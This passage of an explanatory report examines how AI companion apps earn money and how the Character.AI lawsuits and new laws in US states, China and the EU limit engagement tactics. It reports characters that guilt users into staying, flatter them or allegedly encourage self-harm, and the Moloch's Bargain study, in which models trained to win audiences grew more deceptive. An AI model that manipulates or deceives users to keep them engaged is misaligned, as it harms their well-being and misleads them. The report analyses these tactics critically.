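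Moore, who writes for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also finds that essentially all consumer AI revenue has come from subscriptions or usage fees. Renewals and purchases should therefore influence how most characters are tuned more than advertising does, at least for now.

A larger platform can make money from a conversation without showing an ad in it or charging for it. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize advertising across its apps. A short chat about a planned wedding could be worth more to Meta than a long one about a dragon. That gives the company a reason to favor characters who ask personal questions, although its published training method rewarded replies that annotators found engaging and did not reward getting users to disclose personal information.

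### The subscriber who talks little

A company that charges a flat subscription profits most from customers who are attached enough to a character to renew but rarely talk to it, because each hour of conversation costs the company money without raising the fee.

More conversation still pays if it makes renewal likely enough. In a business with no ads or purchases, another hour is profitable when:

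increase in the chance of renewal > inference cost per hour ÷ monthly subscription price

If an hour costs 5 cents and the subscription brings in $8 a month after commission, the threshold is about 0.6 percentage points. The first few hours with a new character could easily meet it, but the fiftieth hour of the month probably won't. The company therefore gains from features that strengthen the bond but use little computing, such as remembering an exam, sending a short morning greeting or keeping an album of shared moments.

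Tuning a character for renewals is partly good for users, because the company has no financial reason to make the character resist a goodbye at midnight, provided the user comes back. But a company can also raise the chance of renewal by making cancellation painful. A user who hardly talks to a companion any more may keep paying because cancelling would feel like abandoning it, or would erase years of memories. Low use can therefore be a sign of a healthy product or of a customer who feels trapped.

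### How cheaper inference changes the incentive

The median price of inference fell from about $30 per million tokens (fragments of words) in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The 2026 price is largely for better models, so the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen even further. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and warned that the fastest declines might not last.

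Suppose that a subscriber's first hour in a month raises the chance of renewal by 4 percentage points, and that this effect halves with every further 12 hours. With the same $8 subscription:

| Inference cost per hour | Renewal gain needed for an hour to pay | Most profitable monthly use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.63 points | 32 hours |
| 0.5 cents | 0.063 points | 72 hours |
| 0.05 cents | 0.0063 points | 112 hours |

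Each tenfold fall in cost adds 40 hours to the use the company wants from a subscriber. The exact hours depend on the invented numbers, but they rise as cost falls whenever extra use still helps renewal a little. The reward for each added hour shrinks, however. At half a cent, going from 32 hours to 72 raises monthly profit by less than a dollar. As inference gets cheaper, the company loses its reason to cap use before it gains a strong reason to increase it.

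Falling computing costs affect advertising more sharply, because each extra hour of use brings in ad revenue directly. If Character.AI had cut its computing bill by about two thirds while earning the same from ads, ad revenue alone would have covered the remaining bill. At the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate, the cost of a given capability falls fivefold a year, so a cut of that size would take about eight months.

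The company's costs fell much more slowly. Bot Mutiny gives its monthly computing bill as $13.8 million in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, and the 2026 figures work out to $7 million, even though Sacra reports a change in January 2026 that halved the cost per token. The bill also depends on how much people talk and which model answers them. Companies that spend their savings on bigger models, voice or video will still have some reason to limit use. Token prices could also rise again. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that suppliers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers.

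Advertising may remain just as important as inference gets cheaper. In the *Monetizing Intelligence* model, a platform with lower costs offers better service and shows fewer ads to some users. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because better service makes the remaining ads more valuable.

### Competition and "Moloch's Bargain"

With hundreds of companion apps on sale, a company that leaves out a feature that keeps people using its app may lose users to one that includes it. Competition can also help users, who can leave an app whose characters nag them. Competition works best on faults that users notice early, such as a high price, constant ads or characters with poor memory. Dependence that develops over months is harder to foresee, and once it has developed, the user would have to leave the character behind to switch apps.

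*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling a product, promoting a political candidate and posting about a news story. For each item, such as an Amazon electronics listing, a model wrote competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 different audience members, who explained what they thought of the messages and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the method, which the table covers, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

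El and Zou tested the trained models against the untrained ones on new items. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. They also used GPT-4o to compare each message with the original information and flag harmful messages.

| Harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's messages flagged | Llama's win rate | Llama's messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
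| Disinformation in elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail not in the listing. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

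The results don't prove that messages won because they were dishonest. Qwen barely got better at selling, yet its misrepresentations rose by 40%. Fine-tuning itself may have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase came from competition.

The simulated audience predicted one human judgement well. When people compared product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training, they preferred the one written after training in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Nobody bought or received the watch case, so the test did not measure purchases or returns. El and Zou compared simulated and human judgements only for the sales task.

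For characters, the experiment most closely resembles earning money from gifts or ad clicks, where a single message can bring in a payment. It is much weaker evidence about subscriptions, since a subscriber talks to the same character for months and can catch it lying. Flattery or an exaggerated show of need might go undetected for that long, because the user has no product listing to check them against.

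### What holds companies back

Companies can lose customers by using tactics that users resent. The farewell experiments suggest that this gives companies a reason to drop replies such as one where the character grabs the user's arm, but not to drop the "one more thing" line.

Reputation matters most to companies with other business to protect. MiniMax and OpenAI, for example, could lose business customers over a scandal about companions. A small app with no other product has less to lose from bad publicity, unless the publicity leads an app store or payment company to drop the app.

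Developers can also turn down money, as Vedal did when he asked Neuro-sama's fans to stop giving. But he owns the business, and employees with doubts can be overruled, as some testers were when OpenAI released its April 2025 update. Employees' scruples seem to matter most when someone senior shares them or the numbers are already bad.

Optimizing too hard for a proxy can fail to increase engagement itself. Meta's version 12, for example, scored well on the reward model but did not increase user engagement. Such failures make companies more careful about measurement. Meta tightened its checks but kept the same goal, so the risk of such failures should restrain companies less as reward models improve.

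All four forces mainly discourage behaviour that users notice and dislike, or that fails to raise use. They do much less to discourage a character that people enjoy and miss, even if those people would be better off seeing it less. The crudest tactics should therefore become rarer, but attachment should remain a selling point.

### Six predictions

The confidence levels below are judgements based on the cases, not results of the formula.

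1. By 31 March 2027, if Vedal holds another subathon this winter, Neuro-sama's channel will have lost at least half of its peak subscriptions (90%). Gifts should again produce a spike instead of a steady income. A tracker showing more than half of the peak still active on that date would prove this wrong.

2. By 31 December 2027, at least four of the five highest-earning companion apps will offer text chat without a daily message cap on their cheapest paid plan, and will ration or charge extra for voice, images or video (70%). The prediction fails if two or more of them still cap text, or if they give away the costlier features without limit.

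3. By the same date, at least five of the ten highest-earning companion apps will sell items or currency that raise a relationship level or unlock intimate scenes or story chapters (75%). Anyone could check this by installing the ten apps, and finding four or fewer would refute it.

4. Advertising will supply less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue in the last quarter of 2027 (80%). It supplies about 5% now but is growing fast. If accounts or credible reporting put the share at 20% or more, OpenAI will have a much stronger reason to care about free users' time than this comparison assumes.

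5. If researchers repeat the farewell audit on at least five commercial companion apps by 30 June 2028, appeals to the fear of missing out will be more common than claims that leaving hurts the character (65%). In the first audit they were less common, at 16% of manipulative replies against 21%. The same order in the new audit would count against the idea that companies drop the tactics that cost them customers.

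6. By 31 December 2028, none of the companies behind the five highest-earning companion apps will have published a randomized comparison of two of its models that reports users' well-being after at least a month (85%). One such publication would be enough to prove this wrong. Companies have little reason to publish one, because an unfavourable result could hurt sales and help people who want to sue.

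## Character.AI and the cost of being sued

The profit-per-user formula has no term for harm to users, but a company that expects lawsuits has to add one. Families began suing Character.AI in October 2024 over harm to their children. The company settled five cases in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits probably helped change the product, but they do not seem to be the main reason the company failed.

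### A large audience that paid little

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and released Character.AI in September 2022. Users chat for free with characters, most of which other users created. A subscription, c.ai+, costs $9.99 a month and offers extras such as faster replies. In mid-2025 the company began showing ads and added a scrolling feed of content that users share. It added in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

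Users brought in only 44 cents a month each, despite the hours they spent in the app. The chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that monthly subscription revenue had at times been below $1 million and had peaked at $2.8 million. At $9.99 a month each, that peak is about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. The true number would be somewhat higher if many people paid a discounted yearly price or if the company counted revenue after app-store commissions.

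Character.AI's founders left before any family sued the company. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that took them and dozens of colleagues back to Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

### From the first lawsuit to the states

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that his long and intimate conversations with the app's characters were responsible. Two families in Texas sued that December, and several more followed in September 2025. These families accused the app of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In early January 2026 the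 company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms.

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, alleging that the characters' design "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing" (Kentucky Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). In a later filing, the state alleged that characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

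Other states had been investigating since Garcia's lawsuit. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### When a chatbot's design counts as a defect

Under American product liability law, a company can owe damages for an injury caused by a defect in its product. A common test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Garcia's lawyers applied this to the app, objecting to its lack of age checks and to characters that imitated human mannerisms, as well as to particular things the characters had said.

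The company argued that the First Amendment protects the characters' words, as it protects songs and games that people have blamed for suicides. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expression in the conversations. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

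The judge ruled early in the case, when a court has to assume that the alleged facts are true, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. The case then settled before a jury or an appeals court could decide whether a character's words are protected speech, whether the design was defective, whether it caused the death, and how much a company would have to pay if it did.

The line between design and expression is also hard to draw for a trained character. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is expression, but it may also result from a decision to train on conversation length. If a court treats such messages as design, a company's own A/B tests could become evidence against it. A company that tested a less clingy version and kept the clingier one would find it hard to argue that no reasonable alternative existed. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason not to run such tests.

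Kentucky similarly alleges a "defective and unreasonably dangerous product", and adds that the founders knew the risks. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release, citing safety concerns. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that the plan for Character.AI was to "launch as fast as we can". Evidence that a company knew of a danger can make negligence easier to prove and increase damages.

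### What the company changed

Around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI added a reminder after an hour of use and pop-ups that direct users to a suicide prevention line. In December 2024 it introduced a more cautious model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it began offering parents weekly summaries of their children's use. Its biggest change, announced on 29 October 2025, was to end open-ended chat for users under 18 in late November. Minors could still create videos and guided stories.

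Families had filed a new group of lawsuits six weeks before that announcement, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Kentucky argues that users can easily get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate, and that the stories still depict explicit relationships and violence.

Monthly users fell from more than 20 million in 2025, according to an estimate Kentucky cites, to about 12 million in 2026. The end of open-ended chat for minors probably explains only part of the drop. The states say minors hold 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts, or about 10%, though some children will have registered as adults. The two monthly figures may also be based on different counting methods.

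In August 2026, nine months after the change, the company took in $5.3 million, matching its highest monthly revenue. Advertising had grown quickly by then, so revenue might have been higher still if minors had remained in the chats.

### How much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy

Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News). The company's figures give a rough upper limit on its legal costs.

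| Monthly amount | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Computing, average for January–August | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January–August | 2.5 |
| Loss, as of August | 8 to 9 |
| All other costs, including legal ones | 3.8 to 4.8 |

If August's computing and salary costs were close to the average, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month even if it had paid nothing for lawyers, settlements, marketing or anything else in the last row. This supports its statement that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

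The lawsuits may have done more damage by discouraging investors. A company that loses money every month has to keep raising more, and few investors want to fund one that might owe unknown sums to an unknown number of families. Adams also wrote that many employees quit because they doubted the company would last. The size of this effect is not public.

### Adding liability to the profit formula

Expected liability is the chance of a claim multiplied by what a claim costs, including legal fees. The company subtracts it from the profit on each user:

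profit = (a × h) + (S × r) + G − (c × h) − (k × D)

The first four terms are the same as before. Here k is the chance that a month of use leads to a claim from that user, and D is the average cost of a claim.

Character.AI's record gives a rough idea of k for minors. If the app had about 2 million users under 18, the five settled cases over some fifteen months work out to two claims per million minors per year. The other numbers below are invented. A hypothetical app has a million users under 18 and earns 20 cents a month from each after computing costs. Safeguards would reduce that income by a sixth and halve the number of claims. Ending open-ended chat for minors would eliminate both the income and the claims.

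| | Open-ended chat | Chat with safeguards | No open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after computing costs | $2.4 million | $2.0 million | 0 |
| Expected claims per year | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Profit if a claim costs $200,000 | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | 0 |
| Profit if a claim costs $1 million | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Profit if a claim costs $3 million | −$3.6 million | −$1.0 million | 0 |

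The company makes the most money by changing nothing if a claim costs less than $400,000, by adding safeguards if it costs between $400,000 and $2 million, and by ending the chats if it costs more. At $1 million per claim, liability for unrestricted chat comes to 17 cents per user per month, out of the 20 cents each user brings in. Even very rare claims can change the best decision because income per user is so low.

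An adult subscriber who brings in $8 a month would be worth keeping even at the same rate and cost of claims, so a company could respond to liability by protecting minors and leaving everything else as it is. Confidential settlements also make it harder for other companies to know what a claim costs, so they may guess too low and change nothing.

### Why the threat of lawsuits is limited

Harm is hard to attribute to a companion. Chat logs give families an unusually complete record of what the product did, but families can't tell from them what the user would have done without it. The survey linking companionship on Character.AI to lower well-being has the same limitation. The strongest cases are therefore those in which a character said something shocking shortly before a disaster. As a result, companies have a good reason to filter conversations about suicide, but much less reason to make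 characters easier to leave.

Small companies may also be unable to pay. If the app in the example belonged to a company worth $1 million, a $3 million claim could cost its owners only $1 million. They would do better to keep the chats, with safeguards, while a company that had to pay in full would do best to end them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Character.AI entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On 2 December 2026 it announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, bid over $32 million for the app, its models and its brand, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M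 cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. If the court approves both bids, the cash will come to about $45 million, less than the debts. Families and states with unsecured claims would share whatever remained after secured lenders and the costs of the case were paid.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would generally not have to pay for past harm, though it would be responsible for what the characters do under its ownership. People harmed before the sale may still be able to sue others, which is one reason lawyers also name founders and wealthy partners such as Google as defendants.

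Selling the app could also undo some of what the lawsuits achieved. Forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court in October that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The states set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's draft contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale because of children's private chats (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI says the buyer will maintain its safety standards and will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

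Mild harm to many people rarely reaches court. Suppose 5 million users of a companion app each lose some sleep, a loss each would value at $40 a year. The total harm is $200 million a year, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $40. A class action can combine such claims, but the users would need to show that they suffered in much the same way, and the app's terms may require them to go to arbitration individually.

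A state avoids this problem because it can seek a penalty for each violation. Kentucky's consumer protection law allows up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 young users, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, although a bankrupt company might never pay it. Some states have also created new rights to sue over companion chatbots.

### The Federal Trade Commission

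The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for a family to sue. In September 2025 it ordered Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

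In January 2025 advocacy groups had already asked the FTC to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for designs that encourage emotional dependence. That month the FTC also referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. In June, consumer groups complained to the agency about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists.

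To bring a case, the FTC has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, which would cover the lost sleep in the example. But it also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would therefore have an easier case against a misleading subscription screen, or a character that claims to be a licensed therapist, than against a character that makes people feel guilty for leaving.

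For a first unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC can usually get an order for the company to stop, but not a fine. It can seek fines if the company breaks that order, while the federal law on the privacy of children under 13 allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first violation. A company with a companion app for adults could therefore keep its most profitable design until the FTC orders it to stop, and risk little more than legal fees.

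## Laws on companion chatbots in the United States, China and the European Union

Legislators have started writing rules specifically for companion chatbots because general consumer law is slow to address chatbot characters that make people feel guilty for leaving. Twelve American states had passed such laws by September 2026. China's national rules took effect in July, and the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules in September. Most of these laws protect children far more than adults. They could quickly change what companies offer minors while leaving companies free to tune characters for adult subscribers much as before.

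### California's reminders and right to sue

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that reply in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer service bots or game characters that talk only about the game. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. An operator without a protocol may not let its chatbot engage with users, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, an analysis of a later bill. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human.

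People injured because an operator broke this law can sue, as TechInformed's *California passes SB 243* explains. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes small harms worth suing over, since 10,000 people with $1,000 claims could together seek $10 million.

The right to sue, however, covers only the duties in the law, and none of them concerns how a character responds when a user says goodbye. A teenager who stayed up because a companion begged them not to leave would have no claim under SB 243 unless the operator had also broken one of its rules, for example by failing to show a reminder. An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that clause. The remaining duties take some staff time and reduce a company's income very little.

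California has since passed a second law, SB 1119, which generally requires risk assessments, independent audits and "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour toward children, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's S9051B restricts the character's behaviour directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legal text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Seven of them affect how companies keep users or earn money:

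| Restricted for minors | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions | Most companion characters |
| Implying a personal relationship with the user | Friends, partners and relationship levels |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Pleas to stay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Training on thumbs-up or hearts |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Check-ins that start a conversation |
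| Using personal or health details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory, a common subscription benefit |
| Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Training on engagement signals, in some cases |

The other five cover deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, promoting self-harm or drug use, encouraging secrecy or isolation, sexual content, and any companionship feature the attorney general adds by regulation.

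The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This covers ChatGPT as well as Talkie, and perhaps an AI streamer that answers its audience's chat. It exempts customer service systems, tools that businesses use internally, and research or productivity tools that cannot respond on other topics.

Operators also have to treat every user as a minor until an approved age check shows otherwise. They may accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult. An adult who refuses the check should therefore get the restricted version, which gives companies a reason to make the check quick.

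The clause on engagement bans engagement-optimizing outputs only if they "supersede" the companion's guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company with few guardrails. The ban on emotional appeals is probably more restrictive. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave and make them feel guilty. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is plainly an emotional appeal. But the "one more thing" line, which kept people longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, may be legal because it appeals to curiosity.

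Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. At Character.AI's rate of 44 cents per user per month, an app would need about 4,700 users to earn that much in a year. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that trains reward models on its users' behaviour, as Chai did, losing a model could be a bigger loss than the penalty. If a group of companies structured itself to avoid liability, the court can make affiliated companies pay too, which partly addresses the judgment-proof problem.

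### The pattern across twelve states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that existed before Hochul signed S9051B. California, Hawaii and New York already had laws in force, including an earlier New York law from 2025. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

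All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also add protections for minors; the exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's older one. These protections generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximize engagement, such as points or rewards. They also include tools for parents to manage privacy and screen time. Most of these protections apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

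Washington's statute, House Bill 2225, has some of the most specific clauses on engagement. With minors, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a chat, cut back or delete the account
- prompting the user to come back for emotional support
- praising the user excessively to prolong use
- discouraging breaks
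- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The last clause is unusual because it restricts a sales method. An app could still sell a minor a new outfit for a character, but the character could not say it would feel unloved without one. The rewards clauses in other states could affect Paradot's relationship points and Linky's currency for daily visits. Subscriptions and advertising remain legal, but apps that follow these rules will have fewer ways to get young users to return and see more ads.

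Connecticut's law goes further and forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Since almost any language model is capable of saying almost anything, a cautious company might conclude that it has to keep minors out.

### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if these don't involve such interaction.

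Unlike most of the American laws, the Measures restrict engagement tactics for adults as well as children. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Measures (2026) sets out 32 articles, of which four deal most directly with dependence:

- Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
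- Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction a goal of the service.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI when a user shows signs of dependence.
- Article 19 requires an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, including by voice or keyword, the service has to stop promptly and may not use further conversation to hold them back.

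Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. In the translated text of the rules, however, the reminder applies to all users.

Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Companies have to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which guardians can see a summary of the minor's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The Measures let guardians set time limits but do not set a daily maximum.

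A company also needs a safety assessment before it launches such a service or adds such features, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the report to the provincial internet regulator. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, so regulators will see figures that many companies do not publish. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

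The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct a problem, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for harm to someone's life or health. Talkie and Xingye together earned about $2.1 million a month in 2025, so the maximum fine equals about ten hours of their revenue. An order to stop the service, or removal from the app stores, would cost far more. Other Chinese laws can carry heavier penalties where they apply.

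Article 10 concerns what a company optimizes for, so it affects every source of income from companions. A manager who tuned a character for conversation length could argue that engagement is not addiction, but internal messages celebrating users who cannot stop would weaken that argument. Under the Measures, a company also needs separate consent to train models on chat data that contains sensitive personal information, which people often share with companions.

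### What changed from the draft

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that covered any emotional interaction by text, image, sound or video (Jia and Long, 2026). The final version requires the interaction to be continuous and lists exempt services. These changes should exclude most general assistants when people use them for work, but general assistants that hold long personal conversations are harder to classify.

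The final version is stricter than the draft on children. It bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, while the draft would have allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. Two other duties became looser. The draft would have barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives, but the final version instead provides for guidance and warnings for elderly users. The draft would also have required a person to take over a conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. In a crisis, the final version provides for necessary help and a call to a guardian or emergency contact.

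The Chinese government also wants the industry to grow. Article 6 of the rules encourages companies to develop companions for elderly people and services for children, and *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists healthy development among the rules' aims. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration has a separate draft on digital virtual humans. That draft may matter more for AI entertainers, whose relationship is with an audience.

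It is too early to measure the effect on income. MiniMax's latest accounts end on 30 June, two weeks before the Measures took effect, and do not separate Xingye's income from that of Talkie, the company's international app. The Measures apply to services for the public in China, so MiniMax has to change Xingye but can leave Talkie unchanged. Comparing how the two apps respond when users say goodbye would be a useful test of the rules, although differences in language, users and characters would complicate it.

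### The European Union's proposal and existing bans

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, chatbots also could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

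Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Extra rules would prohibit chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games from switching on automatically or appearing prominently, and would prohibit the service from encouraging minors to use them. These rules would affect Meta's characters on Instagram.

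The proposed KIDS Act does not set a minimum age for companions. Children under 13 could not hold accounts on many social media services, but they could use a companion if a parent enabled and controlled it, according to *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026). The European Parliament had earlier called for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, with parental consent allowing access from 13 (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the Act, so its final terms may differ.

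Fines could reach 6% of revenue, according to IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026), an AI-written news report published just before the official presentation. If that figure is right, a company with MiniMax's 2025 revenue could be fined up to about $4.7 million, nearly 160 times the largest fine under the Chinese Measures.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which already applies, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to significantly distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans protect adults too, and companies that break them can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. But a single clingy reply that delays a user's exit by a minute would hardly count as significant harm.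 A regulator would have a better case if a companion led a vulnerable person to spend their savings or cut off their family.

The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to protect minors, with exceptions for micro and small companies. The European Commission (2026) cites that law's guidelines on AI features, virtual currencies and designs that can lead to excessive spending or addictive behaviour. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, note that companions may fall under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and data protection law, none of which is specific to them. Goutbeek (2026) considers the existing rules insufficient and wants the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, to cover companions. The Digital Fairness Act may be the better opportunity to change how companies treat adult subscribers, since the KIDS Act protects only minors.

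| Law | Main limit on engagement | Who it protects | Enforcement | Income most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Break reminders every three hours | Known minors | Injured users can sue | Hardly any |
| New York S9051B | No emotional appeals or flattery; little memory | Anyone not shown to be an adult | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Subscriptions and purchases |
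| Washington HB 2225 | No guilt on leaving, prompts to return or pleas for gifts | Minors | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits | Gifts and purchases |
| China's Interim Measures | No goal of addiction; prompt exit; two-hour reminders | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Fines, suspension, removal from app stores | All income from companions in China |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | No design likely to create dependency; no memory by default | Minors | Fines, reportedly up to 6% of revenue | Subscriptions and platform use |
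| EU AI Act | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Everyone | Fines of up to 7% of turnover | Extreme cases of any kind |

None of these laws does much to limit merchandise or licensing, so a company could follow all of them and still sell a child a plush toy of a favourite character.

### Whether reminders and time limits work

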